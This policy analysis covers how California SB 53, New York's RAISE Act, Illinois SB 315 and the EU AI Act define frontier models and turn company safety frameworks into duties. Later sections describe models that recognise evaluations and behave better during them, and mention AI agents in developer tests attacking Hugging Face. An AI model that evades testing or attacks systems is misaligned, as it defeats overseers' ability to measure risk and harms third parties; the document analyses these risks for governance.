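Parameters are mainly the model's adjustable weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, producing the model's output takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Correcting the weights then takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six.

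Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^25, operations. This is nine times the European threshold but 10% below California's. The developer then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations to improve the model with reinforcement learning and other training. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so the total is 1.05 × 10^26 operations and the model is a frontier model.

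For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. A sparse model might have a trillion parameters but only 49 billion active at a time. If its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12), or about 8.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Using the full trillion by mistake would give 1.8 × 10^26, which is about twenty times too high and above both thresholds.

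This model falls below the thresholds in both California and Europe. Training it on about four trillion more tokens would put it over the European threshold, but it would need about 340 trillion tokens in total to reach California's. Both thresholds are based on training compute rather than parameter count, so a model with a trillion parameters can fall outside laws about the largest models, which a legislator might not expect.

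An inspector can also estimate the computation from hardware. If 50,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and the developer keeps them busy at 40% of that speed for 60 days, the run takes about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. The inspector could check this figure against records of chips and electricity without learning how the model works. But when a run is this close to the threshold, a small error in the assumed 40% could put the estimate on the wrong side.

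### Whose computation counts

SB 53 doesn't specify whether a developer must count the computation used for failed experiments or for generating artificial training data. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a model far above 10^26 operations, but it could determine whether the act applies to a model near that threshold.

The act is also unclear about models trained by more than one company. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company trains it further with another 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 seems to make the result a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. Read literally, the act could cover the model without placing duties on anyone.

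The state could reply that the first company's operations count toward the second company's total, because the act requires that total to include the original training run. That reading would close the gap, but a university that downloaded a very large model and fine-tuned it for a few hours might then also count as a frontier developer. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning that would have excluded the university, but SB 53 omits it.

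### What the line misses

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a dangerous capability that first took 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold, would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, or an eighth as much. The threshold would still cover the newest and largest models, but over time developers could build models with the same dangerous capabilities as earlier ones without reaching it.

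Fixed thresholds can also become too broad. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much training computation in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. If that happens, many ordinary products far from the frontier will eventually exceed 10^26 operations. Whether that threshold is too high or too low therefore depends on whether lawmakers want to cover the most advanced models or all the dangerous ones.

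Training thresholds also don't count computation during use. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then let it work for hours on each question. Even if the extra time gave it the abilities of a much larger model, its training total would not change. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a model's training total is the same whether it runs as one agent or a thousand.

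Distillation lets a developer transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one. Suppose a company distils a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations into one that takes 2 × 10^24. California's definition would cover the large model but probably not the small one, because it doesn't require the developer to add the large model's operations to the small model's total. New York's original version would have covered the small model if the computation for it cost more than $5 million.

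The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have dealt with this more simply. A developer that had trained one model above the threshold would have had to publish its risk assessments for any new foundation model it released, including small ones. It could have excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but it would have had to explain how it chose them. The September amendments removed foundation models below the threshold from these duties. The whistleblower rules still cover those models, because they protect certain employees of a frontier developer who report a catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models.

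The threshold is also hard for outsiders to check. The leading companies have not published the training computation of their closed 2026 models, or the parameter and token counts that would allow a good estimate, and SB 53 does not require them to. Its transparency report must give a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not the number of training operations that brought the model under the act. Anthropic's proposal treats a model's size and cost as confidential, so independent evaluators could see them but not reveal them.

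In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on outside analysts' estimates, which suggested that only a few models exceeded California's threshold. A company that publishes a framework under SB 53 in effect accepts that it is covered. If a company publishes no framework and its estimated training compute is close to 10^26 operations, the attorney general may have to obtain its internal records. Outsiders can check open models more easily, since anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, but they still need the number of training tokens, which the developer may not disclose.

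### A filter or a verdict

In the 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. They argued that compute is easy to measure, known in advance and hard to reduce without losing capability, so a regulator can use it with little effort to find models that deserve a closer look. They thought evaluations of a model should determine which safeguards it needs, because compute is not precise enough for that.

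Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She pointed out that small models often outperform much larger ones, and that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She expected fixed thresholds to fail. If governments used computation at all, she wanted them to adjust the threshold as the field changed and to use an index that combined several measures of risk.

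They disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Heim and Koessler also rejected computation as a final measure of danger. The 2025 California Report took a position between them. In passages the Assembly committee quotes, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that computation thresholds, if governments use them "at all", may work best as "an initial filter". They still thought computation might be the most attractive cost-related measure, since developers' data sets and spending are hard to compare.

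SB 53 sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but no official examines whether a model above it is dangerous or whether a model just below it should be covered. The only other test is revenue, which measures a company's resources rather than its models' risks. This approach is easier to defend for disclosure duties than it would be for a ban, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. But it leaves out dangerous models below the threshold.

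A sharp compute threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry about such a "regulatory cliff". A company that planned a training run of 1.01 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 2% with almost no loss of capability. The incentive is strongest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue and no other frontier model, because crossing the threshold would bring all the heavier duties at once. A company that already has other models far above the threshold has little incentive to keep a new one below it.

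### The revenue test

In July 2025, the committee took up the working group's criticism of computation as a test and amended SB 53 to require that a developer have more than $100 million in annual revenue to be covered. It cited Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, published earlier that month, which suggested a threshold of about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The legislature adopted only the revenue threshold, and in September it raised the figure to $500 million to satisfy opponents.

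The revenue threshold can exclude a well-funded new laboratory. A company could raise $10 billion from investors and train one of the world's most powerful models before it sold anything. It would be a frontier developer but not a "large" one, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cover the company once it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

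The test is also slow to cover fast-growing AI companies, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earned $480 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

California's revenue test is otherwise broad. It combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A corporation therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. An investor without control is not an affiliate, even if it paid for most of the computation. The test also counts revenue from any source, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would face the heavier duties. Anthropic's revenue test would count only money earned from AI, although its spending test might still cover the chain.

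The best argument for a revenue test is that writing and following a safety framework takes staff, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to hire them. But small companies can build risky models too, as the working group warned.

### Capability tests, designation and spending

A law could instead cover any model that passes a test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice design a pathogen. Such a test is much closer to what lawmakers care about, and it would catch small and distilled models. However, a developer would learn only after training the model that the law applied, too late to meet any duty that should have begun earlier. Somebody would also have to test models from every developer, including those unaware of the law. The results would be unreliable for models that detect a test and behave differently during it.

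Anthropic has suggested adding a capability threshold later, if the computation needed for dangerous models falls. A legislature could combine the two kinds of threshold by requiring a short set of tests from developers above a low computation threshold, say 10^24 operations, and reserving full duties for models that did badly on them. The sparse model in the earlier example would at least face testing. The tests would be the second stage that Heim and Koessler had in mind for a computation filter, but California would need more technical staff to review the results.

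Official designation leaves more to judgement. Under the EU AI Act, regulators can look beyond the 10^25 threshold for training compute and consider a model's parameters, data, training cost, energy use, test results and reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert them to a model that the threshold does not cover. Designation suits unexpected cases, but developers cannot always predict what officials will decide, and they may challenge designations they consider unfair.

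A statute can also set its threshold by spending instead of computation. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that has no compute threshold. It would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and had put at least $5 million into one model. Accountants can check these figures, and a spending rule covers a well-funded laboratory even if it has no sales.

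However, the price of computation changes. If it halved, a run that cost $120 million would cost $60 million and fall below a $100 million threshold, although the model would be just as capable. A company that owns its chips may also report a lower cost for the same run than one that rents them. Reason, a libertarian think tank, objects that compliance would become much more complicated if five or ten more states adopted their own definitions.

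### How the definitions change

Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to provide a way to change both the thresholds and what they measure. Legislators have followed this advice to different degrees. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Anthropic proposes that a US agency review the criteria at least once a year, with legal safeguards against excessive discretion.

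California nearly gave similar powers to its attorney general. Under the July 2025 draft, the attorney general could have redefined a "large developer" by regulation from 2027, using capabilities or money as well as computation. If smaller developers turned out to create substantial catastrophic risk, however, the attorney general would have had to propose a response to the Legislature and could not have added them to the definition by regulation. The September amendments removed the power to make regulations and told the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature.

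The department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that. It must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and public bodies, and consider whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit. It must also consider how simple the test is, whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria closely match those the California Report used to compare thresholds, which is good evidence that the report shaped the statute's text.

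The criteria rely more on computation than on capability tests because a developer can estimate computation in advance with simple arithmetic. However, the figures are hard to verify while companies keep them secret. The department could recommend that developers report their training computation confidentially to the state, which would let officials check which models and companies are covered without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

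Federal law may narrow the department's choices. SB 53 requires it to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as the act's purposes allow. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the department would need a good reason to recommend a different one. Uniform definitions would make compliance easier, but if the threshold became outdated, it would be outdated in both state and federal law.

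In SB 53, the Legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". California has updated definitions in other laws as threats changed. For example, Bommasani and colleagues note that it has amended its data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information.

An ordinary California bill passed in the autumn of 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the department's first report. If the projection the committee cited is right, the largest training runs will have roughly tripled in size by then.

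## How voluntary safety policies became duties to test, publish and be audited

Most of the duties that California places on large frontier developers began as voluntary promises by the leading companies. In SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature calls safety frameworks an existing "industry best practice". The act made that practice a legal duty but left out the companies' strongest promise.

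### Promises, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, to protect model weights from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The commitments did not specify which test result should stop a release.

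Anthropic tried to fill this gap with its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, which promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would not go further without certain safeguards. It called the tiers AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the triggers that each company now uses: Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings, and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels".

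At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish such a framework. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined these in detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

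SB 53 does not make the Seoul promise to stop a legal duty. A large frontier developer must describe how it sets thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release, but the act does not require it to hold back a model that fails the review. These requirements are weaker than the Seoul promise, which was not enforceable, but the attorney general can enforce them.

### What the law adds to a promise

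Before 2026 a company could withdraw its safety framework, keep it secret or ignore it, and risk little more than its reputation. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It also bars large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, and bars all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt, even if they prove wrong.

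The framework must cover ten topics. The developer must explain which abilities would make a model dangerous and how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews the test results and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively within the company. It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights, responds to critical safety incidents, and makes sure that staff follow the rules. Three more topics are how it uses outside assessors, draws on national and international standards, and decides when to update the framework. The last is the risk from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

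The act requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. This wording is weak because a developer could write that it invites outside assessors whenever it thinks they would be useful, and then never invite any.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For a small developer, the report contains little beyond contact details and basic facts about the product. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in the system card, the technical document companies already tend to publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why,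 and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers send their confidential summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" they specify. Such a schedule could be much too slow for a company that starts using a stronger model for its own research every few weeks.

### Employees who report a danger

The state has no routine way to inspect a company, so it depends heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers them when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they are protected even if they turn out to be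 wrong.

An employee who sues over a dismissal has to show that their report more likely than not contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps employees because an employer can nearly always find some other fault, and the employee seldom has access to the emails that would show the real reason.

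Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to whoever made a report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any director the report accuses. These special rules probably don't cover an engineer who works on training speed, for example, but California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report that their company is breaking the act.

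### A model that crosses its developer's own threshold

In this invented example, a large developer's published framework puts a model in a "red tier" if it can break into at least 10 of 20 simulated company networks without help. Under the framework, the developer will release a red-tier model only if its filters refuse at least 99% of a set of 1,000 harmful requests. The developer's newest model breaks into 13 networks, and the filters refuse 970 requests, or 97%.

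The developer, not the state, chose these numbers. It could have used easier networks, set the threshold at 15, or required only that the filters be "appropriate". But because it published the numbers, the attorney general can sue it for failing to comply with its own framework if it releases the model with the present filters.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than one day's revenue for any company that counts as a large frontier developer. A company that expected the improved filters to take a month might find it cheaper to pay the penalty. But it would also have to consider lawsuits under other laws, lost customers, and a further penalty if it had falsely claimed to have followed its framework.

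The developer could instead lower the requirement from 99% to 95%. SB 53 allows this, but the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No official has to accept the justification. It is also unclear whether the developer can rely on the new requirement before publishing it. If it changed the requirement on 1 June and released the model on 2 June, it might argue that it had until 1 July to publish an explanation. The attorney general could reply that on 2 June the only published framework still required 99%. The attorney general's reading fits the act's purpose better, because otherwise a developer could avoid its published commitments by secretly rewriting them before a release.

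Even under its own reading, the company would have to publish the transparency report by the day of release and summarise the results of the risk assessment in it. Outsiders would probably learn from the report that the model was in the red tier, but a short summary might not reveal that the filters had missed the original target.

The rule about filters applies only to release. While engineers improve the filters, the company could use the model internally unless another part of the framework restricted that. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in their developer's own tests, so a promise that applies only at release can take effect too late.

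Enforcing companies' own promises gives their lawyers a reason to take the numbers out. The state would have a stronger case against the company that promised to refuse 99% of the requests and refused 97% than against a rival that promised only "appropriate" filters and released a similar model whose filters refused 60%.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois copied most of California's duties. CSIS also counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. The enacted laws differ mainly in how much detail they require and who checks compliance.

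| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics | As in California, from January 2028 |
| Filing with the state | None | Owners and contacts, renewed every two years | Owners and contacts, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |
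| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty for breaching the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The words "in detail" in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* could matter a good deal. A company that wrote only that it uses "suitable thresholds" would arguably satisfy California's law, but would struggle to call that a detailed description in New York.

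New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to administer the act. The office can make rules, and large developers pay its costs. A company that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to notify the state.

From January 2027 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must include the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about whether the model is safe. The contacts would be useful to officials in an emergency, but the filing requirement, though it resembles a licence, doesn't let them refuse a dangerous model.

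Illinois goes further than California's SB 53 by requiring an audit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine mistakenly credits Illinois with stronger whistleblower protection as well, because companies there must offer an anonymous channel with monthly and quarterly updates. SB 53 already requires both the channel and the updates.

### The Illinois audit

Each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. In the example above, an auditor could confirm from the test logs that the filters refused 970 requests, not 990, and find out who approved the release.

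The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted copies of published documents. The developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These limits protect secrets, but a developer could use them to make a careful audit slow and difficult.

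The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must also name the people who did the audit, describe their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

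State officials may see no more of the audit report than the public does. The act requires the developer to send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency, and even on request the developer need only show them a version "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, but the act doesn't explain how.

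The act bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the act doesn't require it to change auditors after a few years. An auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient. Large companies choose and pay their financial auditors in much the same way, but in the United States a securities regulator and a specialised oversight board supervise those auditors.

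The audit also measures the developer against the act and its own framework, not against an outside standard of safety. If the developer in the example had lowered its requirement to 95% and published a justification, it could pass with filters that let through 3% of harmful requests. An annual audit may also come too late to prevent harm. If a developer releases a model in February and the auditor reports in December, customers will have used the model for ten months.

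*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes more demanding audits, in which outside experts with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. It describes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception. According to the paper, even the best outside assessments in January 2026 lacked features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. The access rules in Illinois could give auditors some of that information, but the law doesn't specify a level of assurance.

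### California's approved auditors

California, by contrast, is preparing to approve auditors before it requires audits. Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026. According to MLex (2026), AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A version from March 2026, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would also have required the state to manage reports of misconduct by auditors.

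SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, covers a more select group, independent verification organisations. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them. The agency must consider whether an organisation can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, and is free of control by the company it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work or has serious conflicts of interest.

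Senator McNerney's office calls the law a voluntary framework, and the act expressly says that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. That description is better than the office's other one, that the law establishes independent evaluations that will help keep AI safe. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for complying with California law and advanced standards for safety well beyond that minimum. The final act instead has working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

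A developer might still volunteer for an audit because, under SB 813, an audit that follows an identified standard counts as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from a model, though the court doesn't have to treat it as decisive. This is a sensible compromise, since shielding every audited company from lawsuits would encourage developers to look for the least demanding auditor.

California's deadline for its criteria is the day the Illinois audit duty begins. Unless the agency finishes early, Illinois will require audits from firms that no state has tested for competence, and nobody will have to hire the expert auditors California designates. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that she expects California's two laws to lay the groundwork for compulsory audits and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit".

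### What a test can establish

Auditors can verify that a developer ran a test as described, but this is of limited use if the test itself is misleading. A little arithmetic shows how much it could matter that some models recognise a test and behave differently during it. If a model would take a forbidden action in a share *p* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, then testers will observe the forbidden action in this share of tests:

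observed rate = (1 − *r*) × *p*

If *p* is 10% and *r* is 80%, testers see the action in 2% of tests, a fifth of the true rate. If a later model with the same *p* recognises 95% of tests, they see the action in 0.5%, so the later model looks four times safer although it is just as dangerous.

Testers can try to make tests look more like real work, and can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. Neither method is reliable, because a test may still contain unrealistic details that the testers overlooked, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Developers should therefore report how often a model appeared to recognise a test, so that outsiders can judge how far to trust the test results. SB 53 does not specifically require this figure in the summaries it mandates.

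A test can also underestimate a model that isn't hiding its abilities. Getting a model to perform at its best, which researchers call elicitation, may require special training, good tools and many attempts. A developer that spends two days on this could miss an ability that determined users find within a month. The developer has a commercial interest in a low result, and the act lets it decide how much effort to put into elicitation.

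Outside evaluators usually test a closed model by sending questions to the developer's computers, where the developer can see them. The developer could then train its next model on those questions, deliberately or by accident, and the test would lose its value. Developers almost never give evaluators the model's weights instead, because anyone who has them can copy the model.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept its own assets hidden from AVERI. Google could remove only agreed parts of its code before inspection. The pilot also used hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software it is running, so that each side could check that the computer was running the agreed program.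 In the technical report, Andrew Trask of the non-profit OpenMined and 29 co-authors acknowledge that the pilot could not verify everything and that outsiders still had to trust Google at some points. The pilot is good evidence that secret tests of a closed model are feasible, and a future audit law could require them.

### Do the duties work?

The most detailed study of company frameworks dates from just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use.

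Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had listed in advance, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

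The scores have limitations. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. The team scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the company kept it, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The percentages don't measure legal compliance either. SB 53 doesn't require a numerical risk limit or an internal audit department, so a company could score 20% and still obey the law. But the study is strong evidence about how far these documents can be enforced. If a framework says that the company "may consider" a pause, it is very hard to prove that the company broke that commitment.

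The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The institute still thought they had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear decision-maker. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect, but the companies' models also became more dangerous over the same period, which would have been a reason to publish more anyway. The institute has campaigned for stricter rules since its pause letter of 2023, so it is not neutral, but its criticisms closely match those of Stelling and colleagues.

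Experts were doubtful about compulsory measures before any of these laws passed. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 American specialists judged 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI among the least promising. Over the three rounds, they became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures.

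The study appeared in March 2026, but the specialists answered in January and February 2025, before SB 53 became law and well before the attack on Hugging Face. They were rating both how desirable and how feasible each measure was, so a low rating for audits does not necessarily mean that audits wouldn't reduce risk. Illinois has since shown that a state can at least enact an audit requirement. The panel's preference for disclosure supports the order in which California acted, and its low expectations of Congress have held up so far.

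There is little evidence of actual compliance. The best-known allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The group argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the framework called for protections against the model acting against its developer's wishes. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

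The dispute shows that enforcement can be difficult even when a company has published a fairly specific framework. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and could then defend itself with its own reading of it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a court could read a framework the same way. But SB 53 has no such rule, and according to Stelling and colleagues, what would count as a violation remained legally unclear.

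A disclosure law can also work even if it never leads to a fine, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published promises. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's risk rating. But outsiders can check only what companies publish, and the reports on internal use are confidential.

### When a company loosens its own standard

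The most serious objection to this kind of law is that companies write the standard themselves and can weaken it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's policy is the leading example. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which is built around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that Anthropic reverse part of the revision.

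Anthropic had already made some of its promises conditional. Mengesha notes that the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. He likes that the rule is public, so others know in advance how Anthropic will react, but points out that it relaxes a commitment and does nothing to reduce the harm. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that all of them could lower their standards together.

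Anthropic's decision has a reasonable defence. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that pauses alone may only lose ground to less careful rivals. If a company would not pause in that situation, it is more honest to say so in advance. The new policy gives readers a more accurate idea of what to expect than a pledge the company would have abandoned under pressure.

But the same dilemma is a reason for the state to set a minimum for every company, as Newsom's panel recommended in November 2026.

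SB 53 could not have prevented the revision, because it lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change with a justification. Anthropic had also published a separate framework for complying with the act in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so the pledge to pause may never have been enforceable under the act. Any company can likewise put modest duties in the document that the state can enforce and more ambitious promises in another. The act still bars it from describing the second document falsely, since the ban on misleading statements covers the company's management of catastrophic risk in general.

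Defenders of the law can point out that it makes any loosening of a company's framework more visible. Stelling and colleagues found that earlier frameworks had sometimes become weaker without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily distinguish a sensible adjustment from a retreat. A compulsory explanation helps outsiders tell the difference. Ziosi and her co-authors write that California still has to settle, among other questions, how detailed frameworks should be. Requiring more detail leaves companies less to gain from being vague, but a detailed rule that suits today's models may be useless for next year's.

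### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the first anniversary of SB 53's signing, President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no one can enforce it in court.

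As written, the accord's provision for an external auditor goes beyond California's requirements. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties and to disclose how far they took part in assessing a model. Illinois also requires an auditor, sets rules on the auditor's independence, access and report, and can fine a company that doesn't hire one. The accord itself has no penalty for a signatory that never appoints an auditor.

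The accord could still have legal effects that its signatories did not intend. If a large developer said that an outside auditor had approved its handling of catastrophic risk when no audit had taken place, California could seek up to $1 million for the false statement, even though the promise to have an audit was voluntary.

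## How the European Union turned the warnings into duties

The White House accord consists only of promises, but the European Union passed a binding law and then filled in the details with a voluntary code of practice. The law, the AI Act, places four short duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A 40-page chapter of the code, drafted by independent experts, describes how to meet them. The chapter includes the Seoul promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. California left that promise out of SB 53.

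### How models entered a law about uses

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI according to its use. Companies selling software to sort job applications would face strict rules, while those selling spam filters would face almost none. This approach doesn't suit a model that can do both jobs and thousands of others. The Council, where national governments sit, added rules for general-purpose AI in December 2022, and the European Parliament proposed duties for foundation models in June 2023.

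The Council acted before the pause letter and the extinction statement existed, so those warnings did not put the subject on the agenda. But in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement's warning in a speech to the Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*).

Two months later, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for the models themselves out of the Act. In a joint paper, they argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI and that model developers should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The French and German governments hoped that their countries' young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American developers.

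Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Most developers of general-purpose models would have to provide documentation, but only those whose models posed systemic risk would have to assess and reduce that risk. The three governments kept a role for codes, but legal duties would back them.

### The definition and the four duties

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the models.

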